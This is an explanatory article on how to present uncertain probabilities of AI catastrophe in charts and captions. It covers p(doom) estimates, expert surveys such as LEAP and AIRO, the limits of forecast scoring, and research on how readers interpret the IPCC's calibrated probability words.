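# Showing uncertain probabilities in diagrams of AI risk

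## AI risk diagrams and the kinds of uncertainty in them

An AI risk diagram is a chart, table or drawing that shows how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, or how events might lead to one. Most of the percentages in such diagrams are personal judgments, because AI has never wiped out humanity and forecasters have no past cases to count. A person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is informally called p(doom). The meaning of "doom" varies with the speaker. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's loss of control over society among its meanings.

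In September 2026 one of these figures reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

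### What a reader needs to know about the number

Writers soon changed the estimate when they repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a data journalist's critique of such estimates, quoted the post correctly but restated it a few lines later as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. The earlier date probably comes from Coxon's "end of the decade", which appeared beside Hubinger's sentence in most of the coverage. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than", and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the passages that news outlets quoted from Hubinger.

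*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025, had already found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. Apart from the 10% figure, this finding has little in common with the statement above.

| Statement | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | None | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None |
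| Hubinger's reply | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None |
| Shendruk's restatement | More than 10% | AI destroys us | 2030 | None |
| Maxwell's headline and summary | 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | No proper safeguards |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual |

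Moving the deadline can more than double the implied yearly risk. Hubinger gave no yearly rate, but suppose for illustration that the chance is exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year. Over ten years, that is about 1.05% a year, because 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105. Over the 4.3 years from the post to the end of 2030, it is about 2.4% a year. If the risk instead starts low and rises as AI improves, the restatement exaggerates the near-term risk even more.

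The event needs to be defined with the same care. A financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths would meet the survey's threshold, yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the survey's top results as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions". Anyone who plots that figure next to Hubinger's is comparing a catastrophe that may involve no deaths with human extinction.

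The conditions on a forecast are harder to spot, because forecasters often leave them out. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said the real worry was superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones). This describes a route to disaster but does not limit the forecast to futures in which superintelligence arrives, so the natural reading is that the 10% already allows for the chance that it does not.

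Finally, the words "I personally think" show that the figure's source is one researcher's belief, not a company estimate or a model's output, and people dispute whether such beliefs should be given a percentage at all. The ">" is also part of the message. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that when forecasters publish only a lower bound, readers don't learn the actual estimate and anchor on the lowest number in the range. The commenter offered no experimental evidence, but Maxwell's headline is an example, since it changed "more than 10%" to "10%".

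### The main kinds of diagram

The simplest kind of AI risk diagram is a list of p(doom) values with a name beside each. Shendruk's list runs from "greater than 0%" for Sam Altman of OpenAI to "greater than 95%" for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It puts Elon Musk at 10–30%, while Scribner puts him at around 20%.

A probability tree splits a catastrophe into steps and puts a conditional probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is a well-known source for such trees. Trend lines plot some measure of AI ability against time, and readers extend them towards a level they fear. Branching scenarios are stories that fork at decisions or discoveries, sometimes with a probability at each fork but often with none.

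Charts of expert forecasts summarise a group's answers. Scribner's article includes one based on the 272-expert survey, a bar chart that runs from dangerous AI capabilities at the top (21.5%) to false information at the bottom (12.8%).

### Four meanings of the same 10%

A mark at 10% in any of these diagrams can stand for four different things.

A figure of 10% in an AI risk diagram can be the chance of an event. The catastrophe either happens in full or does not happen, and the forecaster considers it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Readers can mistake this chance for an amount, such as a tenth of humanity dying. People regularly misread weather forecasts in a similar way. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review by psychologists who run experiments on the topic, cites a German study in which most respondents took a 30% chance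 of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

The mark can also show second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the probability itself should be. One forecaster might put the risk at 10% and expect to stay there. Another might think alignment is equally likely to turn out easy, which would make the risk 1%, or hard, which would make it 19%. The second forecaster's average is also 10% (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19%), so both should accept the same bet today. They differ in how far they expect new evidence to move them. A clear result on the difficulty of alignment would move the second forecaster to 1% or 19%, but might barely shift the first.

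People outside AI companies seldom hear how uncertain a stated probability of AI catastrophe is. Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put it, while the public hears something closer to an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster. Readers can use both the uncertainty in a forecast and the forecaster's confidence in it when a display shows both. In two experiments with forecasts of overnight temperature, *Uncertain About Uncertainty* found that people made more cautious decisions when the forecasters admitted to low confidence. The second experiment also varied the spread of the forecast, and participants used both, though the spread had the larger effect. Forecasters of AI catastrophe lack the long record that gives weather forecasters'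 stated confidence some meaning, so the result shows only that readers can combine the two kinds of information.

Uncertainty also comes from the spread between forecasters. An average of 10% can come from ten people who all answer 10%, or from nine who answer 1% and one who answers 91%, in which case nobody in the group believes the number on the chart. Real groups can be nearly as scattered. Shendruk reports that in a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, answers on AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, while the highest group median was 4.75%. A single dot at the median would hide almost all of that spread. A single cell in the 272-expert survey's heatmap would do the same. MIT FutureTech explains that each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and that the cell shows the average.

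Finally, a 10% figure may be conditional. It might be the chance of catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence this decade. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence this decade, and no other route to catastrophe, then has an overall probability of 0.5 × 10% = 5%. If the 10% is instead the overall probability, the same assumptions imply a 20% chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, so one person could accurately be listed at 10% or at 20%. The phrase "without proper safeguards" likewise makes Hubinger's figure a forecast for one kind of future rather than an overall forecast. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* handles this better than most lists, with a separate chart of the experts' average answers for a future with "pragmatic mitigations".

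### Visual encoding and false precision

Visual encoding is a rule for turning a quantity into a visible feature, such as position, length, shading or number of icons. In *Uncertainty Visualization*, Padilla, Kay and Hullman distinguish the marks on a page (dots, lines, icons) from the channels that control how they look, such as colour, position and transparency. A designer can encode 10% as a bar one tenth of the full length, as one coloured figure in a row of ten, or as a pale grey on a scale from white to black.

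Using the same encoding for different quantities causes confusion. A grey band from 1% to 20% could show one forecaster's uncertainty about their own probability estimate, the range of estimates in a group, or the gap between a future with strong safeguards and one without them. The band looks the same in each case, so readers can tell which it shows only from the caption.

Colour has a related problem, because people are used to seeing it represent severity. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a study in which professional weather forecasters read a map where deeper colour meant a higher *probability* of rain, and a third of them took it to mean *more* rain. The AI survey's heatmap is similar in that deeper colour means experts gave more of their points to a level of harm, so the darkest cell in a row may well be under a mild outcome. Readers could plausibly mistake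 the darker cells for more severe harm.

False precision means showing an estimate more exactly than its basis supports, through digits, thin lines or sharp edges. The bar chart in Scribner's article has dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. The decimal is legitimate as a report of what people answered, but very fragile as a basis for ranking the dangers. If all 272 experts rated both risks, the half-point gap amounts to 136 points in total, and two people could close it by changing their answers by 68 points each. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, whose own estimate is 10–20%, as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

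Lines can mislead in the same way as digits. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a "time horizon" of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a roughly elevenfold range. A trend line through the central value, without the interval, would make the measurement look far more certain than METR considers it.

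Making a diagram look vague is a poor way to show uncertainty. Hullman and Christiansen, in *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns*, warn against sketchy, hand-drawn styles that suggest imprecision without showing how much there is. A reader who sees a wobbly bar at 10% can tell that the figure is uncertain, but not whether the uncertainty extends to 12% or to 60%.

### Why a shape can override its legend

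Even a careful legend often fails to settle most of these ambiguities, because viewers see the shape before they read the text. In *Decision making with visualizations*, Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies from weather, medicine, finance and other fields. They proposed that viewers first read a graphic quickly and automatically, with their attention drawn to strong colours, edges and lines. Correcting that first reading takes deliberate effort and working memory, and many viewers never do it.

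*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a 2013 experiment in which Savelli and Joslyn discovered by accident that people can read a display of uncertainty as if it showed a definite quantity, a mistake called a deterministic construal error. They showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that would contain the true value with 80% probability. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. People make the same error when they take the cone on a hurricane map for the size of the storm.

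The researchers then tried broken lines, blurred ends, and a key placed inside the forecast, but the error rate stayed about the same. When they replaced the picture with text giving the same information, 94% of people identified the numbers correctly. The 36% error rate comes from temperature forecasts, where readers expect to find a high and a low, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for a chart about AI. The failure of the fixes is more worrying than the rate for anyone who plans to rely on a caption.

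An ordinary chart of Hubinger's ">10%" could go wrong in this way. The obvious way to draw it is a solid bar that stops at 10%, but people tend to judge values inside a bar as likelier than values beyond its end. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes this bias in bar charts of averages, where adding error bars does little to correct it. If the bias also applies here, readers will lean towards numbers below 10%, which Hubinger ruled out.

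## Deciding whether to give a number and what it refers to

Some critics would leave a figure like Hubinger's out of diagrams because they think nobody should have turned the belief into a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they argue that forecasts of AI extinction should not guide governments. They say a government owes people a reason when it restricts what they may do, and a probability alone is not a reason. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, a sensible person would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them privately, and they largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability.

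They know of three ways to back up a probability: past cases, a trusted model, or the judgment of a forecaster with a good record. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

### Past cases and models

Car insurers estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of comparable cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgment. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. When people worried in 2015 that Greece might leave the euro, no country had done so before, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements.

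Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction from AI is much further from anything on record. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Models of AI are much shakier. Several assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, which is itself a guess, and they estimate when the technology might arrive rather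 than whether it would escape control.

The asteroid example also suggests a reply to the critics, since AI already does small amounts of harm that people can count. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, has questions ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) discusses AIRO and suggests that the smaller losses might tell us something about the larger risks.

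Data on smaller AI harms might help estimate the probability of a catastrophe, as data on small asteroid impacts helps for large ones. But the asteroid calculation depends on a known relationship between the size of impacts and their frequency, and nobody has shown that one such relationship covers both self-driving car crashes and a hostile superintelligence. Smaller harms are more useful for checking who is good at forecasting AI harms.

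### Whether anyone can score the forecast

Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to tie each one to something measurable, set a deadline and wait to see whether it came true. Harford notes that this method is not fully satisfactory for a prediction that everyone will die. The alternative is to trust people who have done well on other questions.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, offers a partial test. Its AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Its superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. This result weakens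 Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice that any weight should go to the superforecasters.

Very small probabilities make scoring harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is slightly wrong on only one question in a hundred.

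Suppose a judge uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. F's average advantage per question is then of order ε³, about one in a million, while the variance of the scores from luck is about 0.1. Over N questions, luck shifts the average score by about √(0.1/N), and getting that below ε³ takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ questions, or a trillion. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but a judge using it would still need about 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tiny risks.

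This is too strong. The totals are so large because F and G answer different questions and agree on 99% of the probabilities they encounter. If both instead answered the same 800 questions, all about events with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, about four of the events should happen. G's forecasts imply eight, and F would get the better Brier score more than nine times in ten. A long test on rare events could therefore show that G is the worse forecaster. It still wouldn't show that F was good at forecasting extinction, because skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction.

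AI forecasters could easily take such a test, since they can answer thousands of questions. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still have to find out how far this success carries over to less traditional ones. Good general records haven't produced agreement about catastrophe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the post that launched AIRO, put the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050 at 6%, the median of four leading models' answers, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

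Organisers can also score people without waiting for the outcome, by rewarding them for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, did as well as ordinary scoring in trials such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for forecasts of extinction caused by AI. If there is little evidence to find, people can most easily predict one another's answers by starting from the last published median, so their forecasts would converge without anyone learning anything.

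### What the percent sign adds

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that only the forecaster's reputation supports it. Averaging a group's answers cancels errors that point in different directions, so Shendruk's claim that it only turns many baseless numbers into one is too strong as a general rule. But averaging can't remove a bias that the whole group shares, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect one among AI researchers: people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to enter the field.

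The software engineer Jake Gold has a similar worry about readers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most people without a technical background will hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume that it is an expert estimate backed by evidence. Gold wants researchers to keep warning the public and explaining how things could go wrong, but without giving the number.

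An author who leaves out the number is still judging how likely the outcome is. Someone who calls extinction a serious risk has decided that it is likely enough to matter, but readers can't tell whether that means 0.1% or 30%.

One of the critics' own examples shows how a number can reveal a disagreement. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly take this as proof that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had said only "techno-optimist", nobody would have noticed the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their own limit at roughly 0.015%.

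Policy advice can hide a judgment about probability too. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. Part of their answer is in a footnote, where they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A person can accept this reasonable political principle and still want to know how large a risk would justify a restriction.

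The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses numbers more tentatively. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes as a newcomer who is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position. He still calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, this is 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

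The 0.1% here must mean 0.1 percentage points, as in a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A relative cut of 0.1%, from 10% to 9.99%, would save only 820,000 expected lives. A diagram showing the benefit of a safety measure needs to make this distinction clear.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations of this kind because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify almost any policy. Their objection is good when somebody presents the probability as a finding, but it is weaker against Gowers, who says only what would follow if the reduction were achievable.

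Harford asks what the forecast is for, which is probably the most useful question when deciding whether to draw one. Planners at a mainframe computer company once forecast world demand for computing power without thinking about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have got the figure exactly right and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) is of little use to a reader who wants to know how a catastrophe might happen or which safeguards would prevent it. It is more useful for comparing AI with other dangers or finding out how far two experts disagree.

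### How fine an estimate can usefully be

The best evidence on precision comes from geopolitical forecasting. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), took 888,328 forecasts from a large tournament and rounded them into coarser categories that matched common verbal expressions of probability, including those US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. They then scored both sets of forecasts against what had happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained information.

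This finding is good evidence against the view that numerical estimates of complicated political events are always arbitrary. It may not apply to AI extinction, because the study had to compare forecasts with outcomes to measure how much accuracy was lost by rounding. The forecasters could also find news, history and comparable cases for their questions.

Another problem is that the Brier score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. Reporting q when the true probability is p adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. Rounding 60% to 50% adds 0.01. Rounding 0.08% up to 1% adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much, even though it makes the risk look more than twelve times larger. The difference between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 100 would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

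Rounding to the nearest whole percentage point is a bad rule for AI risk because it would turn 0.08% into zero. One significant figure is a reasonable compromise for small estimates. AIRO's September figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%, and "about 0.5%" would be just as useful to readers. The figure is the median of four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two, so its second digit may not come from any single model.

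### A specification to complete before drawing

Even Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they do ask for a clear explanation of the process and evidence behind each forecast. A designer can meet much of that request by writing down eight items before drawing anything: the event, severity threshold, deadline, condition, whose estimate it is, how the answers were combined, the range and the basis.

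A chart labelled "chance of an AI disaster by 2050" could show very different numbers, depending on how much harm counts as a disaster. A 2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about two levels of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 2% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050.

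Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the number of risks that 272 experts put above 10% fell from 18 to five with "pragmatic mitigations".

The entry naming an estimate's source should also include a date, especially if the source keeps updating the estimate. AIRO's launch post put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 at 6% on 10 September, while Harford's October column gave it as below 5%. Without dates, readers can't tell whether the forecast changed or somebody made a mistake.

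Range and basis need separate entries because a narrow range can rest on very little evidence. For example, if ten forecasters all copy last year's median, their range will be very narrow even though they added no new evidence.

Here is the specification completed for LEAP's questions about AI catastrophe, which were part of its ninth survey (Wave 9).

| Item | What to settle | LEAP Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
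| Event | What has to happen, and what counts as AI causing it | A global catastrophe directly caused by AI |
| Severity threshold | How much harm is enough | Within five years, more than a tenth of those living at the outset die |
| Deadline | The last date that counts | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Condition | Which futures the estimate covers | AI progress by 2030 is slow, or it is rapid |
| Whose estimate | Who gave it, and when | LEAP's experts, 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
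| How combined | Median, average or something else | Median |
| Range | How unsure each person is, and how far people differ | None in the summary's text, which gives medians only |
| Basis | Data, a model or judgment | Personal judgment, with written reasons |

### Reading the LEAP figures

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The organisers chose the sort of people policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. They weight the answers so that computer science, economics, industry and policy each count for a quarter of the expert result.

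The conditional forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a summary of Wave 9. The overall figures, which have no stated condition, come from the AIRO launch post.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 |

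In the summary's headline, the institute says rapid progress brings "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability of catastrophe. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is 12.5x. A fivefold increase would make the 2030 probability under rapid progress 0.4% instead of 1%.

A chart of ratios alone would mislead in the other direction, because it would make 2030 look like the date when the speed of progress matters most. The gap in probability between slow and rapid progress is only 0.92 percentage points in 2030, compared with 4 in 2050 and 8 in 2100. Readers need to see the probabilities as well as the ratio.

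Dividing one median by another also doesn't show what a typical expert thinks. Suppose three experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 5% if progress is slow and, in the same order, at 5%, 1% and 10% if it is rapid. The medians are 1% and 5%, which suggests a fivefold increase. But the experts' own ratios are 50, 1 and 2, so the middle expert expects the risk only to double. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's ratio first and then took the median for a different question, the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI. The same method would give a sounder headline figure here.

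The figures also don't establish that faster progress would *cause* all of the extra risk. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and experts may have allowed for these when they answered. Many did give a causal reason in their written comments, which was that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The institute claims only that the questions "partially" identify the added risk.

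A diagram that shows only the Wave 9 summary's figures for slow and rapid progress should not present them as covering every possible future. In the summary, slow progress means that AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Many outcomes fall between these. In 2025 the panel also had a "moderate" scenario, in which AI was an effective collaborator, but the Wave 9 summary gives no catastrophe figures for a moderate scenario.

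Murphy and colleagues had earlier asked LEAP panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The researchers' summary called the 23% a "chance" of the rapid scenario, but a predicted share of votes isn't the probability of a scenario. Someone could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and equally certain that "moderate" will win. Using these shares as weights to average the catastrophe forecasts would therefore treat vote shares as probabilities.

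The missing range is the biggest obstacle to drawing the results well. In the panel's first three surveys, experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for 49% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51%. Those surveys covered topics such as electricity use and benchmark scores, so the split may be different for questions about catastrophe. A designer who wants to put a band around the 5% should get the individual answers first, because a guessed band would be invented data.

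One of the six conditional forecasts could have this caption: "Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median 5% chance that, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are personal judgments, and their range is not shown."

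## Choosing between words and numbers

A caption for the same forecast could call the catastrophe "very unlikely" instead of giving a 5% chance. A word looks less precise than a figure, which suits a personal judgment, but readers have to guess what probability the author meant. Some organisations reduce the guesswork with calibrated language, a fixed list of words that each stand for a stated range of probability. The best-known list belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

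### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the list in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The list has seven main terms and three optional ones.

| Term | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Main |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Optional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Main |
| Likely | 66–100% | Main |
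| More likely than not | Over 50%, up to 100% | Optional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Main |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Main |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Main |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Optional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Main |

The ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 97% probability is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Every term except "about as likely as not" extends to one end of the scale, so it sets only a minimum or a maximum. But authors who follow the note choose the language that conveys the most information, so readers can infer that an author who writes "likely" probably didn't think "very likely" was justified. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so nobody should make much of the difference between 65% and 67%.

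The second scale measures confidence in five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use some discretion to combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. This level describes how well supported a finding is, not how likely an event is. A roulette player can have very high confidence that the ball is very unlikely to land on 17, because the evidence for a probability of 1 in 37 is excellent.

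The two scales are easy to mix up because "low confidence" sounds much like "low probability". Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives an example from an IPCC summary about climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which abrupt and irreversible changes occur. The IPCC wrote that the exact thresholds were uncertain and that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature, and ended the sentence with "(medium confidence)". A reader can't tell whether the label applies to both claims or only to the second.

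Even government delegates can confuse a probability with an amount. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's calibrated language, reproduces a record of the 2021 meeting at which governments approved a summary line by line. Saudi Arabia's delegation argued that "more than 50%" means "likely" rather than "very likely". On the IPCC's scale, a probability just above 50% is neither. The 50% in that part of the summary also seems to have been a share of the observed change rather than a probability, since the approved text defines a "main driver" as one responsible for more than half of that change.

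### Whether the 2010 guidance is still in use

The IPCC seems to have kept the 2010 note, which the fifth and sixth assessments used, for its seventh assessment. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by a steering committee for a workshop in February and not endorsed by the panel, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) says that authors in one working group had training in uncertainty language after their first meeting in December 2025, and doesn't mention any new guidance. The assessment is at an early stage. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the first draft on physical science for August to October.

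The note remains in use despite much criticism. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) reports complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Miersch and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, object that confidence ratings often come from expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. They would base the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and assess studies by a published method. This would help with questions that many studies have addressed, but much less with AI catastrophe, where there are no past cases to review.

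### How readers interpret the words

An official list of probability words works only if readers interpret the words as the writers do. In three studies, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers usually interpret them differently.

In the first study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave about 220 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC meant. Some people saw only the sentences, some could also consult the official table of terms, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence. Even people who had the table gave probabilities well outside the official ranges. Readers took terms for high probabilities to mean less than intended and terms for low ones to mean more, which shifted both towards 50%.

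Budescu, Por and Broomell repeated the test with a national sample of Americans in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012). People's interpretations again leaned towards 50%, and varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought answers closer to the official meaning and made the terms easier to tell apart. This helped people whatever their views, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI risk.

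The third study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most of them took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean around 70%. Adding the numerical range again brought people's interpretations closer to the official definitions, and the pattern was much the same in every language.

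Carelessness could explain part of the shift towards 50%. If the right answer is 95%, a careless reader can guess at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. If nine readers in ten answer 95% and the tenth answers 50%, the average falls to 90.5%, although nearly everyone understood the word. But carelessness can't explain the result for "very likely", where the typical answer was about 20 points too low.

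*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment with 924 people on how much printing a numerical range beside a probability word helps readers interpret it. The experiment used the official scale for US intelligence reports, which gives each word a range. The share of interpretations that matched the scale was 32% without any guidance and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Putting the same information in a pop-up or a table that readers could click to open brought no substantial improvement.

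A diagram should show the range right next to the word, since a key in the corner is the equivalent of the table that people ignored. Even with the range printed in the sentence, a third of interpretations were wrong. The studies tested statements about climate and intelligence, so the error rates could be higher or lower for AI. The pull towards 50% is a particular concern for small risks, because a designer who replaces "2%" with "very unlikely" to sound modest may leave readers with a much higher figure in mind.

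### How severity and wording change the meaning

Readers can also take the same word to mean different probabilities for different events. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may adjust their interpretation to how bad the outcome would be, but researchers disagree about whether readers infer a higher or lower probability when the outcome is worse.

Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using specific language to describe risk and probability*, worried that readers would underestimate the probability of severe outcomes. People often use stronger words for more serious dangers, so readers may expect exaggeration and take "likely" to mean a lower probability when it describes a disaster than when it describes a shower of rain.

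Harris and Corner (2011) found the opposite in *Communicating environmental risks*. In three studies, people gave *higher* probabilities for the same word when the outcome was severe. These studies kept the event equally common and changed only how bad its consequences would be. Harris and Corner noted that earlier experiments had not separated severity from rarity, because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones. A reader might give a low figure for a "likely" earthquake simply because earthquakes are uncommon.

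This is the better designed test of severity alone, but events in a real diagram also differ in rarity. Human extinction is as severe as an event can be and has never happened. Its severity may lead readers to take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability, while the lack of precedent may lead them to take it to mean a lower one, and no experiment shows which effect would be stronger. A printed number gives readers the same starting point, whichever effect influences them more.

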